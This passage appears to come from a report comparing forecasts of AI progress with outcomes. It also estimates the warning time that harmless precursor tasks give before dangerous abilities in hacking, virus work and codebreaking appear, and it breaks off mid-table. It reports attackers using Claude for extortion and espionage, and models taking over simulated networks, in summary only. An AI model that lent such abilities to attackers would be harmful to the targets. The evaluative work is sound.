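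Even the 39 tasks aren't all worded the same way. The seven that rule out further human input are all new, and five of them are among the seven tasks with the latest predicted dates. They may be harder than the others, but if the condition itself made respondents more cautious, part of the predicted gap between, say, a Putnam victory and a machine learning paper comes from the phrasing.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, also lists framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski responds by pooling the inconsistent answers, giving equal weight to the questions about tasks and occupations. The median expert then gives a 20% chance that machines will be able to do everything by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. This 55-year range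 summarises the experts' beliefs more fairly than either 2047 or 2116, but it is of little use for planning.

Under both wordings, respondents did expect work like their own to be automated late. Asked for an occupation that would be among the last automated, they most often named computing and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by jobs in the sciences (77). They also placed AI researchers after surgeons, truck drivers and shop assistants, and producing machine learning papers after wiring houses. Owen's finding that AI can't yet automate AI research fits this order, but the record for tasks within those jobs doesn't, since people use Claude most for programming and AI has beaten the forecasts by the widest margin in mathematics. The respondents were computer scientists, and they may have known the difficulties of their own work much better than those of an electrician's work.

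## Forecasting tournaments and yearly surveys

AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would reach certain milestones, but left later readers to decide when it had. Organisers of forecasting tournaments specify in advance the outcome, the deadline and the source they will use to decide the answer to each question, so they can score the probabilities or numbers that forecasters give. This avoids most of the disputes over wording that made the 2023 survey hard to judge, but it limits the questions to things that somebody already measures, which for AI are mostly benchmarks.

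### The Persuasion Tournament of 2022

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people forecast threats from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were experts in one of those fields, and others were superforecasters, who had been among the most accurate entrants in earlier contests about world politics. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that later happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

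| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, and the superforecasters were further off. They were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

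The forecasters' errors about AI seem to be mainly about timing. All four are in the same direction, and both groups gave the lowest probability to Olympiad gold, which did come after the high scores on MMLU and MATH. We can't calculate a concordance from these figures because each probability refers to a different level of difficulty. But the superforecasters did get the order of AI and climate technology wrong. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and almost ruled out Olympiad gold by 2025. AI reached the gold standard by that deadline, while the machines removed only 0.01 million tonnes.

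Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat the trend formula. This comparison covers all 38 questions, so it doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the AI results. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which such formulas are hard to beat. Pooling forecasts also helps less on the AI questions, because pooling cancels errors in opposite directions, and both groups erred in the same direction.

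We also can't use these results to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust, because accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how much risk people saw by 2100.

### Five benchmarks in 2025

AI Digest (2025), a website that explains AI trends, ran a survey with much shorter deadlines. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people predicted how AI would do by the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through social media or a newsletter. The respondents expected unusually fast progress, and half thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress.

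| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

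On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code a model starts with, and 1 matches a solution by human experts. The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The forecasts were 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified, 13 points too low for OSWorld, and 20 points too low for Cybench. The OSWorld comparison is rough because the benchmark's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

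The overall FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks, because it was accurate only by combining forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had scored about 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it.

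Of the four tests scored in percentages, the forecasters expected SWE-bench Verified to finish with the highest score, followed by Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath. They ordered five of the six pairs correctly, missing only that Cybench would finish ahead of SWE-bench Verified, which it did by about a point. But their predicted order was also the order of the starting scores, so ranking the tests by starting score would have been equally accurate.

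Predicting which scores would rise most is a better test of skill.

| Benchmark | Predicted gain (points) | Actual gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 38 | 38.7 |
| OSWorld | 35.5 | 48.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33 | 25.9 |
| Cybench | 27 | 47 |

The forecasters ordered three of the six pairs correctly, about what guessing would give. The result is the same if the scores are converted to log-odds, the scale underlying Ho and colleagues' ability estimates. Four tests are too few to prove that the forecasters had no skill at ranking. Still, they predicted individual scores well but not which domain would improve fastest.

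Part of the Cybench error came from the survey. AI Digest told respondents that the best score was 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had added the same 27 points to 45%, they would have predicted 72%, halving the error. Measuring the gains from 45% also raises the ranking's result to four pairs out of six.

Respondents' reasons for their Cybench forecasts suggest two further causes. Some respondents said the tasks were hard, but they did not extend the trend in scores. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, since evidence that a model can hack would bring more scrutiny. This expectation can make a forecast too low even if the forecaster is right about what the model can do.

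For SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that reasoning models suited the tasks, that companies were competing to raise their scores, and that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores start climbing. Epoch AI considered these arguments sound and was puzzled that the score stopped near 81%. It doubted that faulty tasks were the cause, because other analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10%. OpenAI's later audit makes faulty tasks a more likely cause, because it implies that a model solving only the valid tasks would score about 84%, below the median forecast of 88%.

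General optimism about AI didn't help much with predicting differences between domains. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the benchmarks as those who expected it later. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that staff at the AI Futures Project, which published it, did particularly well on Cybench compared with other respondents. But one of them did worst on SWE-bench Verified and two did worst on RE-Bench, in each case because they overestimated progress. Someone who expects fast progress everywhere will seem good at predicting whichever domain moves fastest.

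AI Digest repeated the exercise for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, how much AI speeds up work, and public opinion. The survey closed on 25 January 2026, but its questions cover the whole year, so a full comparison won't be possible until January 2027.

### A 30% chance of higher biological risk

AI Digest also asked about dangerous abilities, using the 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI used the framework to rate its models' risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. Respondents gave the probability that each rating would rise during 2025.

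| Risk area | Change | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Happened |
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Happened |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Happened |

A model could reach the high level for chemical and biological risk by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or by giving someone with basic training enough help to create a known one. Many respondents argued that new threats would be too hard for a model, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. They also didn't expect models to give novices meaningful help, but Epoch AI judged that GPT-5.2 reached the high level in this way. It noted that biologists and superforecasters had made the same mistake in a separate study.

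This error was again about timing. Models reached the medium levels for autonomy and cybersecurity before OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released that month, still fell short of the high level in biology. In an earlier report on its Deep Research system, however, OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Biological risk therefore rose last, as the probabilities implied. This order was fairly easy to predict, because biology started from a higher level and had a harder threshold to cross. Predicting it correctly would also have been little help to anyone who had postponed safeguards because the chance was only 30%.

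The outcome is less certain than a benchmark score because it depends on how a company classifies its own models. When OpenAI changed its framework, AI Digest at first expected that nobody could settle the biology question.

### A monthly panel

Yearly surveys give forecasters few chances to revise their views. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a project that instead surveys 339 experts every month or so. The experts include computer scientists, economists and people who work at AI companies or in policy. About 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions.

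The panel made its clearest early mistake on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a round that closed on 20 December 2025, in which the median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the round closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out in the comments that there were only 15 of these hardest problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one. The experts' date was still about five years too late, but the jump in ability was smaller than it looks in percentages.

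The panel was also too cautious about time horizons. In a round that opened on 20 April 2026, it predicted the length of the longest software task that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, before the round had closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

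The experts' figure is close to what the older trend implies. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes log₂(3.4 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months over the roughly eight months remaining. That is about METR's long-run rate since 2019, but by 2026 horizons were doubling roughly twice as fast.

The same experts gave 2030 as the median year for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success, which is later than even the slow trend predicts. Going from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours takes fewer than 1.4 doublings, or less than ten months at the slow trend's rate of one doubling every seven months. AI may already have reached this horizon, since GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of about a working week implies an 80% horizon of about eight hours.

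The panel's later rounds include the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, on catastrophes and cybercrime, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, on the possible benefits of AI. Neither focused on the order in which AI will master different tasks.

### When the rules decide the date

In August and September 2025 the panel estimated when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert probabilities of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Experts who gave high probabilities cited Olympiad gold, rising FrontierMath scores and a claim by Google DeepMind's chief executive that a solution was about a year and a half away, and argued that mathematics is easy to verify. Experts who gave low probabilities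 thought the problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs" that language models couldn't make, and noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years.

Some forecasts were low because of the prize's rules. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after a solution appears in a suitable publication before awarding the prize. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who also works on the panel, says he put only 2% on 2027 because of this rule. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median.

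Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI solved its first Millennium problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Because of the two-year wait, the answer for 2027 will almost certainly still be "no". The experts' 10% forecast will then get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.01, even though AI solved a problem a year before the deadline. Clear rules make a forecast easy to score, but the score may reflect how a committee works as much as what AI can do.

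### Where the errors fall

The worst misses over periods longer than a year were in mathematics. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026. He had also given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by December 2027. He says he expected a bigger gap between problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas. Ajeya Cotra also expected too little, predicting that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she writes that AI seemed to have disproved this by the summer, although the case turned out to be somewhat ambiguous.

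Hacking and biology stand out over shorter periods. Respondents to the AI Digest survey could also give ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 87% of these ranges contained the result for RE-Bench and for SWE-bench Verified, but only 70% did for Cybench. Only 58% did for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, where the median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. By contrast, Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

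Forecasters have also sometimes overestimated AI progress. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a 2021 analysis that found weak signs of a bias towards expecting too much progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI automates its own development within about two years, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised the estimate to about 75% in July. The scenario was still closer to actual progress than most of the panel's forecasts.

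### Whether a trend line helps

A trend line would have corrected some of these errors, such as the panel's date for an eight-hour horizon, but forecasters have to choose which trend to extend. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend put the 50% time horizon at slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her own forecast to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster. METR's November estimate was about a working week, so her forecast was closer than the long-run trend but still much too low.

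Todd says he made the same compromise, often forecasting halfway between the fast and slow trends because in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He also misread low scores, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as if it were a rise from 10% to 12%. On the curve that benchmark scores tend to follow, it takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Forecasts that extend the trend in FrontierMath scores depend heavily on the starting point. The score was 2% in November 2024, 24% a month later with o3, and 40.7% at the end of 2025. A straight line in log-odds from the 2% score through the 40.7% score reaches about 89% at the end of September 2026, while a line from the 24% score reaches about 55%. The best score by then was 94%. In January 2026, nobody could have known which starting point to prefer.

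Choosing a trend that is too slow doesn't make the predicted order of automation wrong if every domain speeds up by the same factor. But the panel's forecasts were off by different amounts in different domains. The experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks in 2030 and, judging by their probabilities, to solve a Millennium problem in the late 2030s. AI seems to have done both within a few months of each other in 2026. The experts could have used an existing trend line for software, but for Millennium problems they had no series of scores, only one human solution in 25 years.

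Driverless taxis will test forecasts in a domain where AI has to deal with streets and regulators. They made 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Mayland assumed that the share would roughly double each year and predicted 2.2% for 2027. The median expert predicted 7.3%, which would require the share to roughly triple each year. When Forecasting Research Institute staff asked Mayland why his forecast was so much lower, he suggested that he had given more weight to regulation and physical barriers. If the share only doubles each year, the experts will have underestimated progress in mathematics and overestimated it in driving, so assuming faster or slower AI progress across the board would not correct both errors.

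## Biology, hacking and codebreaking: which tasks fell first

Forecasting errors are more serious when one of the tasks is dangerous. Repairing software, answering virology questions and solving mathematics problems are useful tasks that draw on much of the same knowledge as hacking, making viruses and breaking codes. If AI reliably masters the useful task first, that task is a precursor, a sign that the dangerous ability is near. By December 2026, all three fields had enough dated results to check whether the useful task came first, and by how long.

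### Software and hacking

METR's time horizons mostly cover software, but other researchers have applied its method to hacking. In July 2025, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) estimated that the best models succeeded half the time at hacking tasks that take an expert six minutes, and that this horizon was doubling about every five months. The best software horizons were then about an hour, ten times as long. The hacking horizon would need 3.3 doublings to reach an hour, so by the lag formula hacking was about 17 months behind software.

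A hacking contest in March 2025 suggests AI's hacking ability did not lag behind its software ability. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports that four AI agents competed alongside thousands of human teams, and the best agent finished in the top 10%. AI could solve challenges that took the median contestant about an hour, which roughly matched its time horizon on software tasks at the time.

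These two results differ by a factor of ten, probably largely because they are based on different measures of human time. A median contestant is likely to be slower than a professional, so using contestants' times makes the AI's horizon look longer. Peters later acknowledged that he had relied heavily on AI to estimate how long his tasks take people, and had given each model only one attempt per task.

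A larger study is closer to the contest result. The AI safety firm Lyptus Research tested models on 291 tasks with the help of ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had hacking horizons of about three hours in early 2026. Horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Extending the faster trend backwards gives a horizon of about 47 minutes in March 2025 and 77 minutes in July, when Peters estimated six minutes.

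Opus 4.6 has published horizons for both software and hacking, so the lag between them can be estimated directly. METR put its software horizon at about 12 hours, four times its hacking horizon. That is a gap of two doublings, or about 11 months at 5.7 months per doubling.

That figure depends heavily on how much text Lyptus let the models process. The limit was two million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per task. When Lyptus raised it to ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. If Opus 4.6 gained as much, its hacking horizon would be about 10.2 hours and its lag only about a month. The table shows the lag under both limits, using METR's central estimate and both ends of its confidence interval.

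| Software horizon of Opus 4.6 | Lag with 2 million tokens | Lag with 10 million tokens (assumed gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (low end) | 5 months | None, hacking is ahead |
| 12 hours (central estimate) | 11 months | 1 month |
| 66 hours (high end) | 25 months | 15 months |

Most of the 11-month lag may therefore come from the token limit. A fair comparison would give the model the same token limit in both domains.

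The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own hacking tests, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and reports horizons at 80% success. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend implied.

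Until those models appeared, the lag was growing slowly. AISI calculates from METR's results that software horizons had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At these rates, hacking falls only another month or two behind each year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that software horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019. With Lyptus's longer-term doubling time of 9.8 months for hacking, the lag grows by about five months each year.

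Mythos Preview may have reversed the order. METR estimated that its software horizon at 80% success was 3 hours 6 minutes. In AISI's tests, it succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, so its hacking horizon at 80% success was probably at least eight hours. The two tests aren't equivalent, though. AISI has few human completion times for those six tasks, and its targets are self-contained systems with known weaknesses. AISI also tested more than one version of the model, and METR may have used a different one.

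The model also did well on longer exercises. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described it as a step up over earlier models. A newer version later took over a simulated company network, a 32-step task, in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the first simulation in three of ten. But nobody was defending these networks and the models started with access to them, so the results don't show how the models would do against a well-defended company.

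### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Hacking is more than one task. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw in software from exploiting it. Finding flaws is less harmful, because defenders need to find them before they can repair them.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. On that trend, a model as good as Mythos Preview would have arrived in about November 2026, but Anthropic gave it to selected organisations in April.

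Mythos Preview's advantage at finding flaws is less clear. In April, 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 level, and in May they recorded 262% more. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. In curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools at finding flaws.

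AI seems to have become good at finding flaws before it became good at exploiting them. The systems in DARPA's contest found 18 unknown flaws in August 2025, while models before Mythos Preview could rarely produce the most serious kind of exploit. That suggests a lag of about eight months, although the dates mark public demonstrations and either ability could be older. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers did not expect AI to find and patch a flaw until around 2033.

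Criminals and spies used AI for hacking while its time horizons were still short. Peters notes that in August 2025 Anthropic reported an extortion campaign in which a low-skilled attacker used Claude against at least 17 organisations. In November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to spy on about 30 targets, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The Lyptus trend implies that models then had hacking horizons of only an hour or two. A model that fails half the time can still be dangerous if the attacker has many targets and loses little by failing.

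Forecasters also underestimated AI's progress in hacking, most clearly in AI Digest's question about Cybench. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that the company would at first limit the model's strongest capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

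### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

The clearest precursor in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments with viruses. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters predicted when AI would match a top team of virologists on this test. Their median forecast was after 2030.

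The researchers then gave the test to five teams of virologists for comparison with AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 matched the best team as of April 2025, so the median forecast was more than five years too late. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) adds that o3 beat 94% of individual experts on questions in their own specialties. Respondents had expected AI to gain most of the abilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040, but it had probably already gained at least one more, the ability to answer long written questions about biological threats.

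The experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists on the written test. The higher estimate assumes that a model able to answer such questions could also help people do the work. AI did help with other written tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), where access to it raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a long virology exercise in which everyone received the key research paper, and novices without AI did about as well as those with it.

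Laboratory work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps of rebuilding a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with the biological safety filters off.

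| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the second came close. People with AI did get further on average. More of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

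So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have done anything from cutting the chance of success by about three quarters to more than doubling it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

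The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete the three core tasks.

| Group | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% | 2.0 |
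| Virologists | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
| All respondents | 27% | 12% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters came closest and virologists were furthest off, mainly because the virologists expected too much of beginners. The virologists also predicted the smallest relative benefit from AI. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how hard the work is for a novice, but the trial is too small to show that they were wrong about how much AI multiplies a novice's chances, since the overall ratio of 2.3 is within its confidence interval.

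In the two biology forecasts, experts expected AI to take much longer to pass the written test than it did, and to be more helpful in the laboratory than it was. Written and physical skill should therefore count as separate domains, as they do for the electrician's work. A single forecast for all of biology will be too late for written tasks or too early for laboratory tasks.

However, some of the laboratory failures came from flawed written advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one of the core tasks, which began with a planning step that needs only a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who got as far as ordering materials, the original analysis had counted 56 as getting the planning step right. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, and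 12 of those succeeded.

The success rate at the hands-on part was therefore up to 41%, instead of the 21% from the original count. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed this task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. And 17 of the 29 with a workable plan still failed, so lack of manual skill may have been a large obstacle too.

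After seeing the trial's results, Parry and colleagues' respondents predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts look cautious, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The respondents may have overcorrected after initially expecting AI to help more than it did.

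AI passed the written test by April 2025, and the trial had found no clear benefit in the laboratory when it ended in August, so the lag between passing the test and helping novices in the laboratory appears to be at least four months. OpenAI began treating its newest models as high risk in biology in July, starting with ChatGPT agent, which would put the lag at about three months. But the company did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice. The trial is the better guide because it observed novices at work.

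### From mathematics to codebreaking

Modern encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve, so mathematical skill is an obvious precursor to codebreaking. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and codebreaking followed within a year.

The first major result concerned HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK was designed to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review, but nobody was yet using it to protect real data. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much faster attack in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this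 branch of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps in an attack fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Leiden University, whose researchers helped design HAWK, confirmed the finding in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

The table sets the dates in the two domains side by side.

| Date | Mathematics | Codebreaking |
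|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Gold standard at the Olympiad | Models can't break even the most basic ciphers |
| June 2026 | | Anthropic tells HAWK's designers about the attack |
| July 2026 | Anthropic announces that Claude Fable 5 has settled the Jacobian conjecture | Anthropic publishes the attack |
| November 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | |
| December 2026 | Claude settles the invariant subspace problem | Anthropic and OpenAI announce weaknesses in cryptography now in use |

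The attack on HAWK came at most 11 months after Olympiad gold, because Anthropic had the attack by June. It barely lagged behind research mathematics. Models settled several open problems in the months before July 2026, around the time Mythos Preview was attacking HAWK, and the most famous proofs came afterwards.

The attack on HAWK didn't need new mathematics. The day after it appeared, the cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that it extends well-known tools, which the AI had applied more thoroughly than people had. An AI that works patiently through existing methods may therefore break a code before it can settle a major conjecture.

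Another reason is that a working attack is easy to check. Anyone can run the code against a weakened version of HAWK and see within hours whether it recovers the key. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Finding the improvement took a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was right, because the attack is far too slow to run. By Wei's law, AI should therefore learn to make practical attacks sooner than theoretical ones, which is more dangerous than the reverse.

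In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Neither company considers the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. The newer US standards for resisting quantum computers are unaffected, and both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

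The companies are withholding the dates of their discoveries and say only that they made them "in recent months". The lag between HAWK and these findings is therefore uncertain, but Anthropic's disclosure to HAWK's designers came less than six months before the public statement.

### Whether anyone predicted it

The main surveys didn't help predict the step from mathematics to codebreaking because they didn't ask about it. AI Impacts' list of tasks covers mathematics and software flaws but not breaking a cipher. The monthly expert panel asked about Millennium problems, and some members gave low probabilities because they thought such problems needed deep new ideas. Even if they had been right, their reasoning wouldn't have applied to HAWK, which was broken with known methods.

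Wei's law implied that AI would automate codebreaking early, since it is hard to do and easy to check, but gave no date. More specific predictions appeared only after the attack on HAWK. Green wrote in July 2026 that AI had a lot of room to make progress against public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Anthropic wrote that many ciphers in use might have hidden weaknesses that models would soon be able to find.

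The December statement supports Anthropic's prediction. It may also support Green's, since the companies' remedy is to replace older public-key methods, but they haven't named the algorithms. Neither prediction included a date or a probability, so they can't be scored. Anthropic was also testing its own models at the time and may have known more than it published.

### The lags side by side

The table lists the best available lag for each pair of tasks and what people had forecast. For hacking, it uses Claude Opus 4.6, the model with a measured horizon at 50% success in both domains.

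| Precursor task | Dangerous neighbour | Lag | What had been forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks | Hacking tasks of the same length | 11 months, or about 1 with a larger token budget | AI Digest's respondents were 20 points too low on hacking |
| Finding software flaws | Exploiting them | About 8 months | The trend put Mythos Preview's level 7 months later |
| Written virology questions | Helping novices with laboratory work | Probably more than 4 months, upper limit unknown | Written test after 2030; 27% success in the laboratory, against an actual 5.2% |
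| Olympiad mathematics | Weakening HAWK | At most 11 months | No question in AI Impacts' survey |
| Weakening HAWK | Weakening cryptography in use | Under 6 months between disclosures | Anthropic expected it "soon" |

The harmless or less harmful task came first in every row, but these pairs were easy to choose in hindsight. In July 2025, a forecaster worried about codebreaking could have watched Olympiad problems, bugs in encryption software or famous conjectures. AI had just reached the gold-medal standard on Olympiad problems, which would have given up to 11 months' notice of the attack on HAWK. Mythos Preview was finding bugs in encryption software by its launch in April 2026, about two months before Anthropic told HAWK's designers what it had found. A forecaster who waited for the Riemann hypothesis would have been five months too late to anticipate the attack.

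## How much warning time a sequence gives

The lag between a precursor task and the dangerous ability near it is never entirely usable. Someone has to notice that AI can do the precursor task, and then a response, such as building safeguards or repairing software, takes time too. Warning time is what remains:

warning time = lag − delay in noticing − time needed to respond.

A positive result means the response is complete before the dangerous ability arrives. If the result is negative, its size is how long people are unprotected.

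Suppose AI's time horizon in hacking is a quarter of its horizon in software, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6 under the smaller token limit. The hacking horizon then has to double twice to catch up. Suppose also that people need three months to notice that AI has mastered the software tasks and six months to respond. The table uses AISI's November 2025 and February 2026 estimates of how fast hacking horizons were doubling, followed by the doubling rate for software horizons in late 2026.

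| Doubling time | Lag (two doublings) | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 16 months | 7 months |
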